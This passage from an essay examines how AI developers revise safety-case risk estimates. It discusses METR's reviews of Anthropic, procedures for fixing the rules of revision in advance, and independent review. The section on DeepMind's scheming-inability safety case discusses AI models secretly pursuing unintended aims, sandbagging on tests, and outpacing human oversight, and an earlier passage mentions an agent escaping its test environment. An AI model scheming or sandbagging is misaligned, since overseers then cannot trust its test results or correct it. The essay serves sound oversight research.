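In a May 2026 review, METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the argument's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. When Anthropic summarised the survey, it counted one missing answer as a negative.

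The mistake favoured the verdict, because a negative answer was the reassuring one, but its numerical effect was probably small. Suppose 14 of 15 employees answer a question and all say no. The 95% upper bound on the share of similar employees who would say yes is then 19%, and counting the missing answer as a no lowers it only to 18%. The small sample is the larger problem, because even 15 unanimous answers are consistent with nearly one in five similar employees disagreeing. The answers are also opinions about what the model can do rather than measurements of it.

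Following up on only some answers can bias a survey much more than miscounting one answer. Suppose 16 people say no and 4 give the alarming answer, yes, and a quarter of each group would change their minds if questioned closely. If the developer questions only the 4 who said yes, one switches and 3 yeses remain. If it questions everyone, 4 people also switch from no to yes, and the total is 7 yeses. This is the same bias as correcting only the factors that are too high, so a reviewer needs to know whether the developer questioned the reassuring answers as closely as the alarming ones.

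METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The lack of reports is the weaker evidence, because a developer could automate some of its own research without announcing it. METR added that it would probably have disagreed with the verdict on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's verdict was probably right, but the company had not yet shown this, because much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared after the model's release.

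### A rewritten threshold for automated research

Anthropic changed its thresholds as well as its estimates. Between the February and August reports, it rewrote the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It listed both changes near the front of the August report.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the research threshold in the policy of July 2026. It has two conditions:

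- Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

A company can meet both conditions while people still do much of the work. The new threshold therefore covers the possibility that, according to METR, the February argument had missed, whether or not METR's criticism prompted the change. It is also easier to check than whether a model could replace researchers, because outsiders with enough data can measure the pace of progress. The rewriting looks like an improvement in both respects, but the word "fastest" makes the threshold harder to reach, since a faster baseline is harder to double.

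When a developer rewrites a threshold, readers may ask whether it did so to avoid crossing the old one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that Anthropic can change its policy at any time. The most direct check is to apply the old and new thresholds to the same models and publish both verdicts.

In August, Anthropic judged that it had not yet reached the new research threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident" in this assessment. One reason is that the models had saturated its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is. A saturated test can't distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one, because both score near the top. METR's reviews give Anthropic's overall rating for this risk as "very low" in February and "low" in August, although ai.rud.is says it stayed at "low".

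In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

Alongside the review, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blog thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main public results:

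- Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- METR's overall judgement was that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, although other causes had played a large part in late 2025.
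- Faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The threshold of 2 falls in the middle of the confidence interval. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about even. With uncertainty of this size, Anthropic could rule out a doubling with 95% confidence only if the estimate were about 1.5 or lower, and a critic could prove a doubling with the same confidence only if the estimate were about 2.6 or higher. Between those values neither side could prove its case, so the verdict would go against whichever side had the burden of proof.

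METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, and this baseline adds more uncertainty. If AI was already speeding up research during that period, the comparison understates AI's total effect. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before then was well above the average, the comparison makes the threshold look closer than it is.

The estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes. One of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models gave an earlier figure of about 1.7. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

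By November, the people closest to the question disagreed more about the verdict than about the evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing for its stock market listing, that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

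### Revisions that went up

Every change in Anthropic's published ratings over this period was an increase. The ratings for misalignment and for existing kinds of weapons rose after the company discovered failures, and according to METR, the rating for automated research also rose.

This does not fit the pattern of a developer refining a failing figure until it passes, but Anthropic started with "very low", which left almost nothing to refine downwards. A developer that starts so low could still favour a good verdict by raising a rating too late or too little, or by leaving its newest model out of the report. The evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating even though it thought it could have defended the old one, and it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents that would embarrass it. But it found the classifier gap only after eleven months, and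 the January incident only after seven. When a low first estimate rises after something goes wrong, other people have been exposed to the risk until then.

### OpenAI's precautionary levels

OpenAI starts from the opposite assumption for some dangerous capabilities. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability level, it treats the model as having reached it and applies the safeguards for that level. Under the same rule, METR's estimate of 1.9 would have been enough to treat Anthropic's research threshold as crossed.

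The rule removes much of the incentive to argue over an ambiguous capability test, but it makes the verdict depend more on the safeguards. In the invented misuse example, suppose the developer keeps its first figure of 0.2 for the share of cases in which the model's help is decisive, because it can't rule that figure out. The risk estimate then stays at 0.02 catastrophes a year, twice the threshold. To pass, the developer has to show that fewer than one attempt in 20 gets past the safeguards. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 60 independent and realistic attempts, all of which fail.

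Pressure for a favourable verdict can therefore move from the capability tests to the safeguard tests. "Cannot rule out" is also a judgement, and a developer could claim to have ruled something out based on a few weak tests. The rule works only if the developer says in advance how strong the evidence has to be.

OpenAI's September proposal on safety cases for training would move the decision earlier. An early decision can prevent harm that a review before release would miss, such as an agent escaping its test environment during training. But the developer knows less at that stage about what the finished model will do, so more of the argument has to rest on default assumptions, which the developer will have reasons to revise as training continues.

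## Fixing the rules of revision in advance

A developer can decide how it will revise its assumptions before it knows how the revisions will affect the verdict. Scientists and regulators outside AI have developed several procedures for this.

| Safeguard | What the developer fixes, and when | Who can check it | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior commitment | The threshold, the assumptions open to revision, the evidence each needs and the stopping rule, before seeing results | Anyone with a dated copy of the plan | Write a vague plan, or write it after a private trial |
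| Blind analysis | Every part of the estimate, before anyone on the team sees the total | The person who holds the total | Work out the total privately |
| Change record | The size of change that triggers a report, before making any changes | A regulator who receives the reports | Estimate awkward effects as zero |
| Error allowance | The number of looks at the data and the risk of a false pass at each, before testing | A reviewer with a complete log of the tests | Take looks that nobody records |
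| Reserved test set | The system and the scoring method, before opening the tests | An outside body that keeps the tests | Leak the tests, or reuse them after a failure |

### Committing before the results

For the invented misuse example, the plan could fit on one page:

- The threshold is 0.01 catastrophes a year.
- All four factors are open to revision, and the team will examine all four before it reports a total.
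- To replace the assumed 0.5 for attempts that get past the safeguards, the team needs at least 300 independent attacks and will use the 95% upper bound on the success rate. The plan sets a similar condition for each of the other factors.
- Revision ends when the team has examined every factor, or on 1 June if that comes first. Any factor it has not examined by then keeps its pessimistic value.

The developer gives the reviewer a dated copy before testing starts. The third item prevents a switch from bounds to best estimates partway through. The last item prevents the developer from stopping at the first passing result, a practice that cleared an unsafe system 61% of the time in the earlier calculation. A plan that only requires "appropriate evidence" would allow both.

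Medicine offers some evidence that committing in advance changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the American National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials but all of the later ones, which required them to declare a main outcome in advance.

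This complete split also makes the comparison hard to interpret, because anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin note that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a further benefit harder to show, and that the institute had become more involved in running trials. They found no sign that the later trials faced tougher comparison treatments, since about 60% used a placebo in both periods. They do not claim that registration caused the drop. The best evidence that it mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If those researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the later trials could have reported a success.

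Psychology shows a similar gap between standard papers and registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 standard papers but in 44% of 71 registered reports. They consider less selective publication and fewer false positives a plausible explanation. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which would widen the gap without any change in honesty.

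Filing a plan without this kind of review seems to do less. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered psychology studies with similar studies that were not preregistered. It did not find a lower proportion of positive results among the preregistered studies, though these had larger samples. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that results favoured new cancer drugs as often in registered trials as in unregistered ones, possibly because companies registered their most promising trials early.

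These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that filing a plan is not enough, and that the reviewer should approve the plan and agree on what would count as a failure before the results exist.

### Hiding the total while revising the parts

Even with a detailed plan, analysts make many small choices as they work, and seeing how each choice changes the answer can influence them. Physicists deal with this by hiding the answer until the choices are final.

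Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe an early case. In 1932 Frank Dunnington published a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, which depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make this angle close to 340 degrees but not exactly 340, so that he could not calculate the result until he had finished everything else. He warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value".

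To see whether this happens, Klein and Roodman compared about 80 past measurements of four quantities in particle physics with the averages published before each measurement and with the modern values. They used a statistic that should be about 80 if the measurements scatter as widely as their stated uncertainties imply. It was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the modern values, so the measurements agreed better with the values accepted at the time than with the modern ones. An undiscovered flaw in techniques the experiments shared could also explain this, and Klein and Roodman do not claim to have proved bias.

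A modern version hides the answer behind a random number. The KTeV experiment measured a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Its software displayed

hidden value = ± true value + C,

where the computer chose both the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. The physicists could test their corrections but could not see the true answer or, because of the secret sign, whether a correction raised or lowered it. They had to reveal the sign early to finish assessing their errors, but revealed the answer only a week before announcing it.

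A risk team cannot copy this directly, because anyone who knows the four factors can multiply them. A better model is an experiment at Brookhaven on the magnetism of the muon, a particle like the electron but heavier. Two groups each measured one of the quantities needed for the answer and hid their results from each other until both had finished. In the invented misuse example, a separate group could revise each factor while only a coordinator saw the total, including the first estimate of 0.1. No group would know whether its revision had brought the total below 0.01, so none could use that as a reason to stop revising.

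However, each group would still know that a lower value for its own factor helps the system pass, so it would be tempted to revise that value downwards. Blinding a risk estimate keeps the groups from knowing when the estimate is low enough to stop revising, but the developer would still need fixed rules of evidence for each factor.

Blinding can also hide useful information. One physicist told of a team that focused on suppressing background noise while searching for an extremely rare decay. The decay was about 100 times more common than the limit from an earlier experiment, and the team could have seen it on the first day. An absurd total can also reveal a mistake, so the coordinator should be able to halt the work if the total looks impossible. Klein and Roodman suggest that a wider group than the analysts should approve the decision to reveal the answer.

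MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) want more fields to adopt blind analysis, but point out that researchers need a reason to use a method that makes desirable results harder to get. A developer who wants to release a product has even less reason, so a regulator or outside reviewer would probably have to require blind analysis.

### A record in which increases and decreases cannot cancel

10 CFR 50.46, the regulation behind the 2200 °F limit, requires American reactor operators to report how every revision changes their calculated result. Under the current text (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*), an operator who changes the accident model, or finds an error in it, must estimate the effect on the peak temperature and report it at least once a year. If the absolute sizes of the effects add up to more than 50 °F, the operator must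 report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

Because the rule adds absolute sizes, an increase of 40 °F and a decrease of 40 °F count as 80 °F, not zero. Duke Energy's *Report Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.46* (2013) shows the difference this makes. It lists these changes for the McGuire plant in North Carolina during 2012:

| Change or error | Effect on calculated peak temperature |
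|---|---|
| The model had ignored that used fuel conducts heat less well | +15 °F |
| A newer program supplied the data on the fuel rods | −75 °F |
| The plant's power rose by 1.7% | +16 °F |
| **Net change** | **−44 °F** |
| **Sum of absolute changes** | **106 °F** |

The net change is below 50 °F, so a rule based on it would not have been triggered that year, but the sum of the absolute changes is more than twice the trigger. The record also shows that a large reduction came at the same time as an error correction that raised the estimate. A reviewer can therefore see where to ask questions, even though the new program may well have been better and the regulator's staff accepted the estimated effect of the fuel error.

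The same record lists five earlier errors with a measurable effect. Each correction raised the calculated temperature, by 117 °F in total, and the final figure of 2,101 °F was 99 °F below the limit. *Nuclear Safety Temperature Calculations*, from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives larger examples. Errors had lowered the calculated temperature by 109 °F at the Salem plant and by 225 °F at Oconee, although Salem's corrected figure was still only 1,660 °F. Examples from a few plants cannot show how common such errors are, but they are a reason to be cautious about the Safety Case Forum's view that errors that make estimates too low are rarer.

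The record has weaknesses too. Operators estimate the effects themselves. Duke Energy's report describes nine changes and errors in detail and gives seven of them an estimated effect of zero, in some cases based partly on engineering judgement. The record also contains only acknowledged errors. According to Power Magazine, the regulator had alerted the industry to the problem with used fuel in 2009, three years before Duke Energy reported its effect.

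An AI developer could keep a similar record using ratios instead of degrees. In this version of the invented example, the team finds evidence for six misuse attempts a year instead of two. The last column shows the product of the sizes of all the changes so far, whether up or down.

| Factor | Old value | New value | Effect on the estimate | New estimate | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
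| Share past safeguards | 0.5 | 0.1 | Divided by 5 | 0.02 | 5 times |
| Attempts a year | 2 | 6 | Multiplied by 3 | 0.06 | 15 times |
| Share with decisive help | 0.2 | 0.05 | Divided by 4 | 0.015 | 60 times |
| Share nothing else stops | 0.5 | Not yet examined | None | 0.015 | 60 times |

Suppose the developer then examines the last factor and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3. The estimate falls to 0.009 and the AI model passes. The revision may be right, but the record shows that the developer made it when the estimate was 1.5 times the threshold. A reviewer therefore knows which evidence to check most carefully.

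### Paying for repeated looks

A developer who wants to test more than once can split an error allowance among the tests in advance. If the overall chance of a false pass must not exceed 5%, the developer can allow 1% for each of five looks at the data. The chance of at least one false pass cannot exceed the sum of the five chances, however closely the looks are related. The shares do not have to be equal. If the last look will have the best data, the developer can allow 4% for it and 0.25% for each of the other four.

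The 59-run reactor test can be repaired in this way. Extending it to 93 runs after a failure raised the chance of a false pass to 7.5%. Suppose the analyst instead plans two looks and allows 2.5% for each:

- **First look:** the plant passes if none of 72 runs exceeds the limit. If the true chance of exceeding it is 5%, the probability of this is 0.95⁷² = 0.0249.
- **Second look:** if the plant fails, the analyst adds 38 runs, and it passes if no more than one of all 110 exceeds the limit. The probability of this is 0.95¹¹⁰ + 110 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁰⁹ = 0.0241.

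The sum is 4.9%, but the true chance of a false pass is 3.8%, because some sequences of runs would pass both tests. Allowing a second test means the analyst has to do 13 more runs before the first look.

Other methods remain valid even if the developer looks after every test and stops whenever it likes. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 10% of attacks get past its safeguards. It starts with a score of 1 and updates the score after each attack:

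- If the safeguards stop the attack, it multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09.
- If the attack gets through, it multiplies the score by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

These are likelihood ratios that compare safeguards letting 2% of attacks through with safeguards letting 10% through. If the true share is 10%, the average multiplier is

0.90 × (0.98/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.02/0.10) = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1,

so the score does not grow on average. If the true share is higher, the score shrinks on average.

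By Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k. Suppose the developer stops as soon as the score reaches 20. The average final score cannot be more than 1, and the sequences of tests that reach 20 contribute at least 20 times their total probability to that average, so their total probability is at most 1 in 20.

The developer can stop when the score reaches 20 and claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of attacks get through. If the safeguards stop every attack, this takes 36 attacks, compared with 29 in a test whose length is fixed in advance. Each attack that gets through adds about 19 to the number the safeguards must stop.

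The developer has to choose the 2% and 10% before testing and count every attack. If the developer could reset a falling score to 1 and start again, the guarantee would no longer hold. Neither method corrects for unrealistic attacks, or for a decision to test only the factors that look too high.

### Reserved tests and discarded estimates

The optimizer's curse also affects the choice between versions of a system. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of its safeguards against the same 100 attacks, and each version would let 10% of such attacks through in the long run. If the results are independent, the version that scores best will typically let only 5 or 6 through. On 100 new attacks, that version would let through 10 on average.

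The developer can avoid this error by having an outside body keep a set of attacks that nobody building the safeguards has seen. The outside body uses them only after the developer has finalized the safeguards and the scoring method. If the system fails and the developer uses the results to improve it, those attacks are no longer a fair test of the next version. Reserved tests therefore take a lot of work, because each round needs new attacks that resemble real ones as closely as the previous set did.

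Reporting every version of an estimate is much easier, and an experiment described in *Many hands make tight work* (2015) shows why it is useful. Silberzahn and Uhlmann gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the other direction to a very strong link. Anyone who saw just one of the 29 analyses would not have known how much the answer depended on the method.

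A developer can go further and calculate every combination of its old and new values. In the misuse example, three factors each have two values that the developer has used or found evidence for, so there are eight combinations:

| | Help decisive in 0.2 of cases | Help decisive in 0.05 of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 attempts a year, 0.5 past safeguards | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 2 attempts a year, 0.1 past safeguards | 0.02 | 0.005 |
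| 6 attempts a year, 0.5 past safeguards | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| 6 attempts a year, 0.1 past safeguards | 0.06 | 0.015 |

Only 0.005 is below the threshold, so a reviewer can see that the pass depends on all three favourable values being right. This does not mean that the AI model has a one in eight chance of being safe, because the combinations are not equally plausible.

### When the plan goes out of date

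The main objection to fixing the rules in advance is that AI changes too fast. A developer might promise in February to use a particular test and find by August that its models have saturated it, as happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Following the plan would then produce little useful evidence.

Nuclear regulators face a slower version of the same problem. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting reactor operators justify alternatives to fixed numerical limits and change some methods of analysis without prior approval, if they use an approved programme for checking their models. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the commission's complaint that operators may now need a licence amendment simply because a better tool differs from the one in their safety report. But a developer can be free to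 change its method without prior approval and still have to report how the change affected the result.

Physicists allow departures on similar terms. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind. A team that finds a mistake after seeing the answer can correct it, but should say which steps it added afterwards. A group at the University of California, Irvine, testing the law of gravity, had an outsider withhold the exact mass of one part of the apparatus until the group had finished its analysis. The group later improved the analysis, but still published the original result.

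An AI developer could follow the same practice. It would record the date of each departure from the plan, the reason for it and whether the team had already seen the result, and it would report the verdict under the original plan beside the new one. Evidence that the risk is lower than expected can usually wait for a planned review, but evidence that it is higher should take effect immediately, because waiting would leave people exposed.

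A developer can also write a new plan for each model or each round of tests, as long as it is written before the results it governs. If a developer departs from every plan, always in the direction that helps the system pass, the plans do little to restrain the developer, but a reviewer can at least see the pattern.

Committing in advance doesn't seem to make the work worse. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers judged 29 registered reports against 57 standard papers. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But researchers who choose this format may be more careful to begin with, and they rarely work under the time pressure of a product release.

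### What AI developers already do

AI developers mainly use prior commitment, by publishing safety frameworks with capability thresholds. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule also settles in advance what happens after an ambiguous test. But developers can rewrite these commitments themselves, as Anthropic did with two of its thresholds in 2026.

Anthropic's reports contain parts of a change record, since the company listed the rewritten thresholds and disclosed that it had raised earlier ratings. But its ratings are words, not numbers, so a reader can't add up the changes. A move from "very low" to "low" might mean that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

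No major AI developer appears to have published a list of which assumptions in a risk estimate it may revise, what evidence each revision would need, and when it would stop revising. Their published risk verdicts also don't seem to use blind analysis or error allowances. AI engineers have long used reserved test sets to measure performance, but it is less clear how often anyone reserves tests to check a risk estimate. METR's own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this, because Anthropic did not design them.

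Blind analysis doesn't require numbers. Anthropic's August argument about misalignment has eight claims. The company could assign each claim to different judges, without telling them the others' ratings, and have someone else combine the ratings under a rule written beforehand. The judges would still know which answers the company preferred, but none of them could adjust a rating to keep the overall verdict favorable.

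## Independent review and arguments for the other side

A developer can write its plan in advance, follow it exactly and still produce a one-sided safety case, because the plan covers only the doubts that the developer thought of. People outside the team may think of other doubts if they have time, access to the evidence and a reason to look.

### Does writing a safety case bias the writer?

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias: they look mainly for evidence that it is safe and tend to overlook other evidence. An author can usually find some favourable evidence even for a dangerous system, so finding it proves little. Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. If they try hard and fail, that is better evidence of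 safety, because they would probably have found a problem if the system were dangerous.

Ryan Greenblatt has a related objection to safety cases for frontier AI. As Feakins and colleagues summarise it, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people's beliefs less accurate, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They say that AI safety cases so far treat a model as safe because the developer can't find anything wrong with it at release. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it. A proper safety case would gather evidence about hazards from the start of development until the system's retirement. For an AI model, it might cover a decision to change training so that the model learns less about making weapons.

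This reply addresses Greenblatt's objection better than Leveson's. Starting early produces more evidence, and the developer can still change the design cheaply. But the company collecting the evidence still wants the same verdict, and it can now search selectively for years instead of weeks. Someone still has to look for evidence against that verdict.

### Doubts that somebody has to answer

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes doubts part of the safety case. It calls a reason to think that a claim might be false a "defeater". In outline, the method works like this:

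1. Anyone examining the case can record a defeater against the claim it threatens.
2. The developer investigates, then answers the defeater with evidence or changes the claim or the system.
3. If the defeater remains, the developer assesses the risk it leaves and tells the person responsible for the decision, who accepts that risk openly or refuses it.

In the invented misuse example, a reviewer could record that nobody had checked the figure of two attempts a year. The developer would then have to find evidence for it, or a named person would have to decide to leave it unchecked and accept the chance that it is too low.

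An obvious weakness of the method is that developers can fill the list with doubts they know how to answer. They can also record a serious doubt and do nothing about it.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the case's main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft.

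Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns. The team then checked the logic, made its own list of ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify using the model.

DeepMind's argument has two steps:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
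- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The second step succeeds if the tests of either of the two abilities are right, but neither set of tests helps if the first step is wrong. As an invented example, suppose each set has a 20% chance of being misleading, independently of the other, and the first step has a 10% chance of being false. Both sets would be misleading 4% of the time, but the whole argument would fail about 14% of the time, and perfect tests would lower that only to 10%.

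The reviewers therefore looked for severe harm that had needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight's loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but a misaligned model with similar access could make a similar change on purpose.

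They also found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They did not publish numerical likelihood ratios because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said that doing so made them examine it carefully, but that the outputs were not directly useful.

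The first counter-case is against relying on tests, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (a model deliberately performing badly). The second is that people may not be able to oversee a system that works faster than they can check its work. The third is that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation and processes behind it.

DeepMind itself had listed some defeaters. It called them important but expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable. It also did not define severe harm, or say whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

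These are serious gaps in an argument for using the model, but they don't show that the model was dangerous. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They also praised the safety case as unusually explicit. Bloomfield helped create the method, so the reviewers are not neutral judges of how well it works.

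### A team that argues against the system

Following Leveson, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to use. This counters the developer's bias with an opposite one. A determined reviewer can find a gap in almost any argument about a new technology, so reviewers should also have to estimate how likely each gap is to matter and how much it would raise the risk.

An influential proposal is for reviewers to read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weak evidence against using both.

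### Estimating before reading the developer's figure

A reviewer who sees the developer's risk estimate first may judge whether it looks reasonable instead of working out the risk independently. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that reviewers form their own view of the residual risk and the weakest parts of the case before reading the developer's assessment. They could not test this on DeepMind's case, which included no figure for the residual risk.

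In the invented misuse example, the reviewer would receive the raw test results and a description of the model, estimate each factor, and give a dated copy of the estimates to a third party. The two sides would compare their figures only after that.

| Factor | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 6 |
| Share past safeguards | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share with decisive help | 0.05 | 0.1 |
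| Share nothing else stops | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Catastrophes a year** | **0.005** | **0.03** |

The reviewer's total is six times the developer's. Their estimates of the number of attempts differ by a factor of three, and their estimates of how much the model helps differ by a factor of two, so the two sides know what to discuss. The comparison doesn't show who is right. Teams in the ammonia exercise differed by even more, though they had no particular conclusion to aim for.

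A pattern over many reviews would be more informative than a single one. If neither side were biased, there would be only about a 1% chance of the developer's risk estimate being the lower one in at least nine of ten independent reviews. But a reviewer trying to prove the system unsafe would produce the same pattern, so the independent estimate should come from someone outside the team arguing against the system's safety.

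Working separately also helps reviewers estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten, or 40%. If the second reviewer's eight are also 40% of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. The two reviewers have found 14 between them, so six remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because reviewers tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

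### A regulator that keeps its own model

American nuclear inspectors estimate risk without relying only on the operator's analysis. When they find that an operator's mistake has weakened a plant's defences, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its significance determination process to grade the finding by how much the mistake raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Grade | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
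|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 |

The commission and the operators each have their own computer models of the plants. If the staff reach a preliminary grade worse than green, they send the operator their reasoning. The operator can accept the grade, answer in writing, or ask for a conference to present its own analysis. The staff then decide the final grade.

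A small refinement can change the color of a finding when the estimate is near a boundary. Suppose a backup pump is broken for 40 days, raising the chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 a year during that time. The total increase is 0.0001 × 40/365, or about 1 in 91,000, which is yellow. If the operator shows that the pump broke ten days later than the staff assumed, the increase falls to about 1 in 122,000, which is white.

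On 31 March 2013, a generator part weighing about 500 tons fell at Arkansas Nuclear One while contractors were moving it. The accident killed one worker, cut off Unit 1's outside electricity supply and caused Unit 2 to shut down. In March 2014 the commission gave preliminary grades of red for Unit 1 and yellow for Unit 2. The operator, Entergy, presented further information at a conference in May, and in June the commission lowered Unit 1's grade to yellow and kept Unit 2's at yellow. Entergy wanted a lower grade and had proposed the refinement itself, but the commission's staff could check it against their own analysis.

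The procedure is still one-sided, because an operator has no reason to request a conference to argue that a green finding should be raised to white. The two models can also share errors, since the commission's staff use information from operators to build and check their model. No government appears to keep a comparable risk model for frontier AI.

### Payment, access and control over the text

AI developers currently choose most of their outside reviewers and decide what to show them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It does accept access and free use of their models. The larger of the two studies METR published in November took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's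 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's disclosures show how much the terms changed between its October review of the misalignment argument and its November work on automated research.

| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | The private risk report, extensive internal data and staff interviews |
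| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | In the larger study, most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What METR could tell readers | That there were no redactions and its conclusions had not changed | Whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

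Anthropic had more power over the October review but used less of it, probably because that review contained little secret information. A reviewer with more access has better evidence, but the company also has more to remove from the review.

A developer that can veto the publication of reviews can distort the public record. Suppose a reviewer endorses a sound verdict 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, so an endorsement is three times as likely if the verdict is sound. If the developer could secretly commission three such reviews, independent of one another, and publish only a favourable one, the ratio for a published endorsement would fall to about 1.5. Announcing every review before it starts would help, because readers would notice if one never appeared. There is no sign that Anthropic has withheld a review by METR.

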